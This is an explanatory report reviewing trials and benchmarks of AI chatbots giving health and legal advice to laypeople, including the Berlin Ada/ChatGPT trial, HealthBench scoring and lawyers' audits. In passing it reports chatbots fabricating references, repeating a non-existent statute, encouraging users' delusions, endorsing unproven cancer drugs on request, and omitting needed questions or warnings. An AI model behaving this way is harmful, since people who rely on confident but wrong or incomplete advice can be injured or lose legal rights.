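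The simulation was a poor guide to which chatbots did better and which cases were difficult, because it did not overestimate every score by the same amount. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on disposition in one scenario than in another, humans scored only two to three points higher on average, and these estimates were imprecise. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human scores. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real participants disagreed with each other.

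One likely reason is that a single model simulated every patient from the same instructions. It was not affected by worry, did not skim the answers, and could turn a page of text into an orderly list of symptoms. Human participants had the same page but often passed on only part of it.

Researchers still use simulated users because they are cheap. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which tests how chatbots should respond to health misinformation, cites the cost and difficulty of recruiting real people for long conversations. Human raters checked whether its simulated users kept to their assigned health literacy and beliefs, but not whether real people with the same literacy and beliefs would write the same messages.

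High scores in tests with simulated patients need to be followed by a trial with real people before anyone relies on them. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. Across 37,200 tests, it interpreted simulated patients' answers correctly 99.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the chatbot can follow a flowchart when the answers make sense, but a frightened person may misunderstand the question.

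Some newer simulators are designed to copy the way people leave out information. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained partly on simulated laypeople who reveal different amounts in their first message. Its developers based the conversation patterns on the collection by Paruchuri and colleagues, but they used only the number of conversations in each category, so a language model still invented what the users wrote. Varying what patients disclose corrects one known fault of the Oxford simulation, but it does not address the second loss, when a person reads good advice and fails to use it.

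### The Berlin trial

Researchers in Berlin got a better result for a symptom checker in a March 2024 trial of 600 people in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 cases based on real patients' descriptions and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, chosen at random, and decided again.

| Correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
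| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Non-emergency cases | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points with Ada but did not change significantly with ChatGPT. This difference is good evidence that Ada's advice helped, because if people had improved simply by thinking about a case twice, the ChatGPT group should have improved too.

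The percentages imply that the Ada group gained 34 correct answers overall, 29 of them on self-care cases. Before seeing any advice, most participants would have taken minor complaints to a doctor, and Ada's advice led some of them to decide they could stay at home. ChatGPT had the opposite effect on self-care cases, where its group lost ten correct answers, though it gained five on emergencies and three on non-emergency cases.

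So ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious, even though their overall accuracy barely changed. Recognising five more emergencies could well be worth ten unnecessary appointments, but each group judged only 22 emergencies, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Ada's group gained almost as many correct answers on emergencies without losing any on self-care cases.

### Why did Ada help more than ChatGPT?

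The most direct explanation is that ChatGPT's models rarely recommend self-care, so a participant who wanted to see a doctor about a minor complaint would seldom have had reason to reconsider. Ada recommended self-care often enough to change some participants' minds.

How the tools present advice may also matter. The Berlin researchers interviewed 24 other people while they used either Ada or ChatGPT. Ada's users liked its estimates of how many people with the same symptoms have each condition, while some of ChatGPT's users wanted such figures and found its answers generic. When a tool listed many possible diagnoses, or contradicted what people already believed, some gave up weighing the information and chose to see a doctor quickly. One woman had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

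Trust may also have contributed to the trial's result. Interviewees assumed that Ada had a reliable medical database because it was an approved medical device, but they were unsure where ChatGPT's information came from. The interviews suggest reasons for the result but cannot show which mattered most.

The Berlin results do not show that Ada would have succeeded in the Oxford trial, because the Berlin researchers entered the symptoms themselves and participants saw only the results screen. Participants had no chance to leave out an important symptom or misunderstand a question, so the trial measured only what they did with advice based on a full description.

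A symptom checker's fixed questions should reduce omissions, because the user doesn't have to know that the speed of onset matters. But people can still answer them incorrectly. In the Swedish test of 69 triage errors, even physicians made mistakes entering symptoms in about one in eight of the usable trials. Ada's advantage could shrink when patients enter their own symptoms. ChatGPT might do better if people could ask it to explain, or worse if their first message was incomplete.

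The two trials also made different comparisons. The Oxford trial compared chatbot users with people who could search the web, while the Berlin trial compared each participant's decision before and after seeing advice. A tool could improve on people's initial decisions and still be no better than a search engine. The overall scores are not comparable either, because choosing the right level from five is harder than from three.

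### Copilot and web search

People also look for the right health service without an expert's help. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025, JMIR AI) describes a study that randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use Microsoft Copilot or Google search. They answered questions about people in rural areas who needed, for example, a nearby mental health centre or help with travel costs.

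Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot was clearly better on two of the eight tasks. Copilot users named the right service for aged care applications 84% of the time, compared with 58% for Google users. For a travel allowance, Copilot users found an average of 4.67 of six eligibility criteria, while Google users found 3.43. Both tasks involve gathering and summarising official information, which language models tend to do well.

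Google users often did better than Copilot users at finding a particular place or phone number, though the differences could be due to chance. For the mental health centre, 69% of Google users and 53% of Copilot users gave a fully correct answer. The scoring did not penalise wrong information given alongside a right answer. This would have favoured long answers, and Copilot users' answers were typically more than twice as long as Google users'.

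Participants were more willing to adopt Google than Copilot, perhaps because they already knew how to use it. The study used a free version of Copilot from late 2024. Before the study, Simmich tested paid AI search tools and found them substantially more accurate than the free ones, but could not give every participant a subscription.

### Studies with newer models

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), Google tested whether people prefer a chatbot that asks more questions. The study gave 130 US adults two chatbots for their own health questions, in random order. One was the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version trained to ask for missing details, with its questions shown separately from its current best answer. The trained version asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the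 standard model.

Participants found the version that asked questions more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation. Conversations that began with symptoms also lasted longer with this version, averaging about five turns instead of just over three. The study used a 2025 model and real health concerns, and asking questions targets the first loss in the Oxford trial. But the researchers, who worked for Google, measured satisfaction rather than accuracy, and participants had no clear preference when asked which chatbot they would choose for a future topic.

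An earlier round of the same research shows that it is not enough for the AI to ask questions. When its questions appeared at varying places in long answers, only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. In the first round, when the questions were easier to see, nearly everyone had answered them.

The largest experiment, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed real patients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The researchers randomly offered a health chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors, usually about a day before the appointment. The analysis covers 11,666 visits to these doctors.

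Offering patients access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had access. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, using it reduced prescriptions by about 27 points and increased testing by about 16.

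These changes match the chatbot's advice. It recommended tests without caution in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them, but usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines. It also raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, and the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' efforts to avoid liability. That is plausible, but the developers may simply have wanted to protect patients from treating themselves.

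The trial shows that chatbot advice can change real care, but not whether the changes were good. Chinese hospitals prescribe too many antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, though some patients may have missed medicine they needed. Total spending did not change, and the researchers found no evidence of short-term harm. Patients with access to the chatbot reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients answered the survey. Doctors found that patients with access described their symptoms more clearly.

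Ordinary use can also be brief. In the logs, patients sent 1,192 messages before 956 visits, or about 1.25 per visit, so most sent only one. A chatbot that needs to ask several questions before it can give safe advice may not get to ask them. However, these patients were about to see a doctor, and might have written more if the chatbot had been their only source of advice.

Another Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The result is encouraging for conversations with people who are actually ill, but the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.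 Because the physicians could step in, it also does not show what would happen without them.

A Chinese trial that finished in July 2025 comes closest to repeating the Oxford comparison with newer models. Its registration, republished on the website Syfrah (2025), describes a comparison of DeepSeek's chatbots with ordinary search engines, using 6,360 participants and 48 cases. Participants judge each case before and after using their tool, so the trial can measure both improvement and the difference between tools. The registration includes no findings.

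The exclusion rule in that design could favour the chatbot. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who finished in less than six minutes with DeepSeek or less than three minutes with a search engine. If careful people take longer, the stricter limit would leave a more careful group of chatbot users.

### How far the results apply to people today

The Oxford and Berlin trials used models from 2024 or earlier, which companies have since replaced. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement in advice across successive ChatGPT versions, although reasoning models such as o4-mini got better at recognising self-care cases. More medical knowledge alone would not fix the second loss in the Oxford trial, because the correct condition was already on the screen, but better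 questions and clearer recommendations might.

Participants in both trials were also only imagining that they were ill. Someone in real pain has more reason to read carefully and can answer questions that a written case does not cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they move. But fear can make it harder to think clearly, and a real patient has no page listing every relevant symptom. Real users might therefore do better or worse than the participants did.

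Low pay may have led some participants to hurry. Oxford participants received £2.25, and Berlin participants received €0.53 for about four minutes, plus €0.06 if their final decision was correct. Hurrying could lower scores in every group, and could lower chatbot users' scores more, since a good conversation takes some effort. It would be less likely to explain why people improved with Ada but not with ChatGPT, as both groups only had to read a screen.

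Real users can also consult several tools. In the four-week diary study by Cao and colleagues, a 22-year-old with chronic nausea used eight chatbots. Comparing answers might reveal a mistake, or it might just add more conditions to choose from. In the Oxford trial, each chatbot user had only one model, which was accessed through an interface for developers rather than the company's own app.

The control group would also be different now. When the Oxford trial took place, AI-written summaries were uncommon in search results, and people who searched often ended up on the NHS website. Someone who searches for the same symptoms today may read a language model's answer first, so a new trial would need to record what the control group saw.

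## How often do chatbots' health answers contain harmful errors, and has anyone been hurt?

Many health questions are about what to take, what to avoid or whether something the person has heard is true, rather than how urgent a problem is. A chatbot can judge urgency correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment. In a test from late 2024, physicians rated 5% to 13.5% of answers to common patient questions unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Newer models appear to do better, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that make them. Doctors and journalists have documented cases where chatbot advice harmed people and cases where it helped, but nobody knows how common either is.

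### Wrong advice and missing advice

A chatbot's answer can include advice it shouldn't (an error of commission) or leave out advice it should give (an error of omission). *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. Asked about breastfeeding with herpes, Google's Gemini suggested expressing milk from the affected breast and feeding it to the baby. The milk could infect the baby, and herpes is often fatal in infants. Asked what to do after a miscarriage, Gemini covered physical care, grief and future pregnancies, but left out the warning signs that call for emergency care and the follow-up scan to check the womb for remaining tissue, which can cause sepsis.

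Omissions, such as a missing warning, are harder for a layperson to catch than a wrong recommendation, which they can look up or ask a pharmacist about if they doubt it.

### Common questions from a search engine

Draelos and colleagues built HealthAdvice, a set of 222 questions taken from those that a search engine suggests to its users. Examples include "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" and "How do I get rid of my headache?" Between September and December 2024, the researchers typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI, which ran on Llama models. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

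The physicians called an answer problematic if it fell below the standard of a written reply from a board-certified specialist, and unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. They rated 31% of answers problematic, ranging from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The share rated unsafe was 5.0% for Claude, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

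The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient, which the physicians counted only when it led to a bad answer. For example, several chatbots recommended water for a child with constipation or mucus without asking the child's age, although water can kill a young baby.

Only one physician rated each answer, and some of the ratings are debatable. For example, GPT-4o advised parents of a child who had swallowed a penny to watch for symptoms and call their paediatrician. The physician marked this down because the child might have swallowed a button battery instead, which needs emergency removal. Asking whether it could have been a battery would be sensible, but another physician might have accepted the answer.

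The four chatbots tended to fail on the same questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine, including "Can you breastfeed with HIV?" If their failures had been independent, the expected numbers would be about 49 and two. However, a strict physician judging all four answers to a question would create some of this overlap. Asking a second chatbot could expose some errors, but the user would still have to work out which answer was right.

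Draelos and colleagues estimate that if 5% of answers were unsafe, there would be over two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. The number of people harmed would be lower, because many users will ignore the bad advice or it will not apply to them.

### Harder questions and a competition

An audit in the journal *BMJ Open* found problems in half of chatbots' answers, largely because the researchers deliberately asked difficult questions. According to HealthDay (2026), Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues put 50 questions to five chatbots in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all subjects that attract misinformation. Two experts in each subject rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

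BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice, which they acknowledged may have overstated the problem. They also defined "problematic" broadly, as any answer that could plausibly lead a layperson to harm or to a treatment that might not work. Advice to buy a useless supplement could count, as could advice to take a dangerous one.

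Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, while closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced nine. A test of only closed questions could therefore make chatbots look safer than they are for people who ask open-ended ones.

BMJ Group reports that 58% of the answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the audit were highly problematic. That figure almost certainly includes the somewhat problematic answers, because otherwise Grok would account for 29 of the 49 highly problematic ones, and the audit found no significant overall difference between chatbots. The audit also tested a version of ChatGPT that was already old at the time. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists it as ChatGPT 3.5, first available in November 2022.

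*Calling Doctor GPT* describes a competition at Penn State University in which 34 staff and students wrote 212 prompts about real and imaginary health problems and submitted them with the answers they received. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate, which leaves about 50 that were not.

Unlike ordinary users, the participants wrote some prompts from a doctor's point of view and could win prizes for the most accurate answers or for the one most likely to cause harm. The university also says the error rate was roughly double that of human physicians, but it does not describe any physicians answering the same prompts. The models dated from 2024 or earlier.

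The Penn State researchers also trained the models further on medical textbooks, guidelines and research articles. A panel of seven doctors and medical students preferred the original versions of Gemini and Llama, and had no significant preference between the two versions of ChatGPT's models.

### NOHARM and questions written by doctors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured harm in more detail, but its cases come from doctors rather than patients. The benchmark's 100 core cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians changed details that could identify the patients and sometimes added missing information.

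Language models then suggested possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Actions with ratings in between carry no penalty for harm. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

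In the latest version, from July 2026, Wu and colleagues report on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools made the fewest. More than 80% of these errors were omissions.

The four tests differ in almost everything that could affect the error rate:

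| Source | Who wrote the questions | Who judged | What counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draelos and colleagues | Users of a search engine | One physician per answer | Advice that could harm a patient who followed it | 5.0–13.5% of answers |
| BMJ Group, on the *BMJ Open* audit | Researchers, to strain the chatbots | Two experts per subject | Advice that could lead to harm or ineffective treatment | 49.6% of answers |
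| Penn State | 34 staff and students | Nine physicians | Inaccurate information | 23.8% of answers |
| Wu and colleagues | Doctors consulting specialists | Three physicians per action, with AI graders | Potentially severe harm from wrong or missing actions | 2.9–24.6% of cases |

The HealthAdvice test is the best guide to the advice the public might have received in late 2024, because its questions are the most like those people ordinarily ask. NOHARM is a much weaker guide for lay users. Its cases include the diagnoses, test results and medicines that a doctor thought relevant, and a patient might not mention any of these. Also, only a doctor can take many of the correct actions.

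The grading was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions involved counselling or follow-up. These omissions could do more harm in direct-to-user advice, because a layperson may not know that they need a follow-up appointment, while a doctor may arrange one without being told to.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every language model did better. The researchers argue that any judgement of AI advice must also count the harm of leaving patients without help, a fair point where specialists are scarce. But few people choose between a chatbot and no help at all, and someone who would otherwise see a doctor needs to know how the chatbot compares with the doctor.

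In a randomised experiment within the study, 101 US physicians wrote better treatment plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they often left out good recommendations from the chatbot, and they scored lower than the leading models did alone. Members of the public in the Oxford trial had also failed to use correct suggestions. Medical training evidently does not prevent this, although doctors are better able to reject bad advice.

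Another benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), found that leaving out what patients needed did more harm than giving wrong advice in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by wrong advice, and Claude Opus averaged 0.79 and 0.16. An Opus model did the scoring, so Claude Opus's result, the lowest for omission, deserves some caution.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

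AI companies often report progress as a score on a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or should not contain. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria, and a language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. Its grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched each other.

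Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the score is the points an answer earns as a share of the positive points available. Suppose that a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

- says that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care: +10
- asks the child's age: +5
- explains that the dose depends on weight: +5
- recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children: −8

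An answer that asks the child's age and explains the dose, but omits the warning about young babies, earns 10 of 20 points, or 50%. If it also recommends aspirin, it earns 2 points, or 10%. A score of 50% can therefore come from a safe but incomplete answer or from one that lacks the only warning that matters, and it does not mean that half of the advice is wrong. Draelos and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that there are endless ways to give bad advice, but HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician has listed it for that question.

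In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reports these scores, which it corrected in September after finding a mistake in its test set-up:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

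OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 fell by about 3.5 points. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points in the same way.

Scores on the original HealthBench have hardly changed across these three models, and OpenAI believes they are close to a noise ceiling, above which increases no longer reflect real improvement. The company recommends HealthBench Professional instead. That benchmark tests tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, so the largest recent gain is on questions the public does not usually ask.

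In April 2026 results on HealthBench Professional, physicians' answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations, so its scores are a poor guide to routine use.

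### How much have newer models improved?

The physicians who judged HealthAdvice had no human answers to compare with the chatbots'. Draelos and colleagues thought that doctors' rate of unsafe answers was probably far below 5%, partly because doctors know their patients and can read their records. OpenAI has since asked physicians to write answers in health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and had a second panel compare them with models' answers. The panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model that OpenAI released in May 2026, higher than the physicians' on every quality it considered. According to OpenAI, the model also missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for needed context.

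These two views are compatible. OpenAI compared the model with doctors who had only the text of a stranger's message, and the model may well write a better reply than they do. A patient's own doctor can also draw on medical records, an examination and earlier visits. The comparison is therefore a fair test for people who have no regular doctor, but not for those who do.

OpenAI also automatically checks real conversations for possible factual errors. By June 2026, the share of health answers with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. The company did not publish the share itself, so it could have fallen from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. With billions of health messages a week, even 0.3% would mean millions of answers with a possible error, though most of these might be trivial.

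Independent tests of recent chatbots are small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four of 11 answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash and four of 11 from Microsoft Copilot contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, while those from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity contained none. None of the 44 answers met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful, but with so few answers, the true rate of harmful ones could be as high as about 7%. Questions about a single wrist injury also present fewer chances for dangerous advice than questions about infants or medicines.

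Chatbots still give unreliable references, which matters because checking a source is one of the few ways a layperson can test an answer. In the *BMJ Open* audit, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that newer models still invented sources. Depending on the group of questions, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

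### People whom chatbots have harmed or helped

The best-known case of harm is a man with bromide poisoning, whom researchers described in a 2025 case report. Fowler reports in *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'* that the man ended up in hospital after asking ChatGPT for advice on cutting salt from his diet. Bromide salts resemble table salt but build up in the body and can cause confusion and psychosis.

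Draelos and colleagues cite a 2024 case report about an elderly man with a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can be a warning sign of a stroke. ChatGPT falsely reassured him, which delayed his care. They also mention a person whose shingles ChatGPT mistook for ringworm, and news reports of people who were jailed after chatbots encouraged their delusions.

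The same researchers list people whom ChatGPT reportedly helped. It contributed to the diagnosis of a boy's tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue restricts the movement of the spinal cord, and of a woman's thyroid disease and cancer. It also prompted a man with rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys, to go to an emergency department. Most of these accounts come from news outlets or social media, so they are weaker evidence than a doctor's case report.

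ChatGPT has given both good and bad medical advice in real conversations. Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, picked 12 medical conversations from a collection of 47,000 that ChatGPT users had made public through shareable links. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gave the answers an average score of 6.5 out of 10. Four earned a perfect 10, and Wachter said he would have got one of the 12, about an unusual liver problem, wrong himself. In another top-scoring chat, after a user described a cough and other symptoms in detail, ChatGPT listed probable causes and the changes that should prompt a call to a doctor.

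Four answers failed, and the worst, which scored 1, combined both kinds of error. A user wanted a funny message explaining why two antiparasitic drugs, fenbendazole and ivermectin, might help a man with a tumour in his testicle. ChatGPT wrote one that called the drugs "worth looking into", although nobody has shown that they work in cancer patients. It did not mention that standard treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers. When Fowler repeated the request in November 2025, the newer version's answer included a warning that there was very little human evidence for the drugs, but it still did not mention that the cancer is highly curable. Wachter gave it only 3.

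Wachter doubted that a layperson could tell an answer that deserved a 10 from one that deserved a 2, because ChatGPT sounded confident in both. A third of the answers failed, but ChatGPT's overall failure rate could be different, because Fowler chose the conversations and people who share their chats may differ from those who don't.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Researchers can't calculate how often chatbot advice harms people, because they don't know how many people acted on it or how many of them were harmed as a result. Draelos and colleagues suspect that serious cases go unreported, because hardly anyone will search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe. Someone who dies at home after bad advice may leave no sign that a chatbot was involved.

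Reports of benefit are just as selective. A surprising diagnosis makes a good story, but someone who avoids a drug interaction after a chatbot's warning may never know whether it would have harmed them. The number of stories is also a poor guide because so many people use chatbots. In June 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If its advice seriously harmed one in a million of them, about 230 people would be harmed each week, far more than the published cases suggest. If it saved lives at the same rate, most of those cases would also go unnoticed.

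It is also hard to tell what would have happened without the chatbot. The man with the transient ischaemic attack might have waited anyway, and the man with rhabdomyolysis might have gone to hospital when his symptoms got worse.

Surveys include people who never appear in case reports, but they have not measured outcomes. In KFF's March poll, 42% of users did not report following up with a provider. That group includes people who correctly treated a cold at home, as well as any who ignored a serious illness. To tell these cases apart, pollsters would have to ask what the chatbot advised, what the person did and what a doctor later found. They would still miss anyone who had died or was too ill to answer.

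A trial can measure a chatbot's effects by offering it to some patients at random and following everyone. The Sichuan hospital trial did this and found no evidence of short-term harm, but its patients were about to see a doctor who could correct the chatbot's advice. Patients used the chatbot before only 956 visits, and even if none of those had involved serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about three in 1,000 visits.

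## How good is AI legal advice for people without a lawyer?

Chatbots often do well on legal questions written by lawyers. They do worse when a layperson leaves out a decisive fact, and they seldom point out that it is missing. Since ChatGPT appeared, far more people have been suing in US federal courts without a lawyer, but they still almost never win a judgment. The evidence is more limited than in medicine, and much of it concerns disputes that reached court.

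### What makes legal questions hard

The right answer to a legal question depends on where the person is. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' answers to a worker who had shouted "I resign, effective immediately" at a manager and walked out. GPT-5.5 began its answer by stating an assumption that the worker was in California. This helps, but a worker in Texas would still have to notice the assumption and know that it mattered.

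Deadlines are a second difficulty, because a person who misses one can lose despite having a good argument. The time allowed depends on where the person is and which document they have received, so an answer based on the wrong state's rules can also give the wrong date. Some mistakes cannot be undone. Escher and colleagues note that immigrants who relied on unlicensed human advisers have missed deadlines for legal residency, and that some have been deported.

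Users may also misdescribe the law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) includes a case in which a man got stuck on a speed bump and received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The UK has no statute with that name, but GPT-4o repeated it and explained what the section prohibits. A lawyer who answered the same question presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the offence is different. The lawyer also noticed that the man "rode" over the bump, so he might not have been in a car.

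Clients often don't know which facts matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, asked eight law students and eight students without legal training to read real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then describe each case from memory as if they were the person suing. Both groups wrote about the same amount, but the law students included 86.6% of the facts central to the dispute and the others 68.1%. The groups were tiny, and all the students had read a court's orderly account of the case. A real client knows what happened better but has to pick out the relevant facts from months or years of events.

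The same researchers gave incomplete descriptions to three advanced language models. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the responses included a warning that essential facts were missing, while 34.4% to 41.3% simply predicted the court's decision.

Telling models to ask questions helps but does not solve the problem. In a larger test based on 432 judgments, the researchers instructed ten models to ask for missing facts when necessary. Claude Opus 5 was best at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but scored only 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a question was needed, it asked at least one useful one within two attempts in 74% of cases. Even after the models had asked their questions, their predictions scored 24% lower on average than when they had all the facts from the start. A language model played the client, and real clients may give less helpful answers.

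### How lawyers have graded the answers

In the most relevant expert review, Escher and colleagues wrote 65 scenarios based on US court decisions about people who had practised law without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. Each described the client's situation in the first person, followed by requests for advice or legal documents. The researchers gave the scenarios to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and classified 58.4% of the responses as work that only a lawyer may do. Even excellent advice would count towards that figure, so it is not an error rate.

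To judge quality, four attorneys each read ten conversations in their own field. They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Lawyers most often complain about fake cases, but these attorneys were more concerned that the chatbots encouraged users to rely on the answers without asking for essential facts. In immigration cases, the chatbots presented a confusing mix of options, including steps that could draw the attention of officials seeking to deport the user. Some also asked for sensitive information they did not need. Conversations with a chatbot lack the legal confidentiality that usually protects what a client tells a lawyer.

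Forty conversations can show how the advice goes wrong, but they are too few to estimate how often it does. The user's requests were written in advance, so a chatbot that asked a good question might not have received an answer. The attorneys also did not grade advice from human lawyers for comparison.

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared emails that several models and a legal expert each wrote to advise a client with a consumer complaint. GPT-4 scored highest on all three criteria, and the expert scored below every model. However, the test had only one task and one expert, and the scenario already contained the facts needed to write the email.

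The choice of grader also affects the results. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) used a language model and a lawyer to grade answers to 50 legal questions. The language model ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while the lawyer preferred GPT-4.1 mini, but both ranked Llama 3 last.

AI does better on tests of professional legal research, but these tests remove most of what makes lay questions hard. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy on 200 US research questions, and all four AI products scored higher overall than lawyers working without AI. Law firms supplied the questions, which indicated the jurisdiction to search. AI does worse on longer tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 test of complex legal tasks in which the best model fully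 passed only about a quarter.

### When a chatbot should say "see a lawyer now"

Legal under-referral means failing to tell someone that they need a lawyer now because of a deadline or hearing. A chatbot would do this if it improved a tenant's letter of complaint about damp but ignored the tenant's mention of "some papers" that came from the court last week.

A useful referral would tell the tenant that the papers may set a deadline, explain what could happen if the tenant misses it, and suggest who could help today. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, that might be a legal aid organisation or a free advice line. Ending every answer with "consult a lawyer" would not solve the problem, because the tenant would get the same advice as someone disputing a £20 refund, much as a symptom checker might send everyone to a doctor.

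As with medical referrals, even a small chance of a deadline justifies a call to an advice line, because missing the deadline would do far more harm than an unnecessary call. Any mention of court papers should therefore prompt a referral.

Escher and colleagues found that newer chatbots recommend lawyers less often, even in high-stakes cases. Every scenario involved a serious legal problem, so in most of them a chatbot that didn't recommend a lawyer probably should have. Without trivial disputes, the test could not show whether older models had also referred people needlessly.

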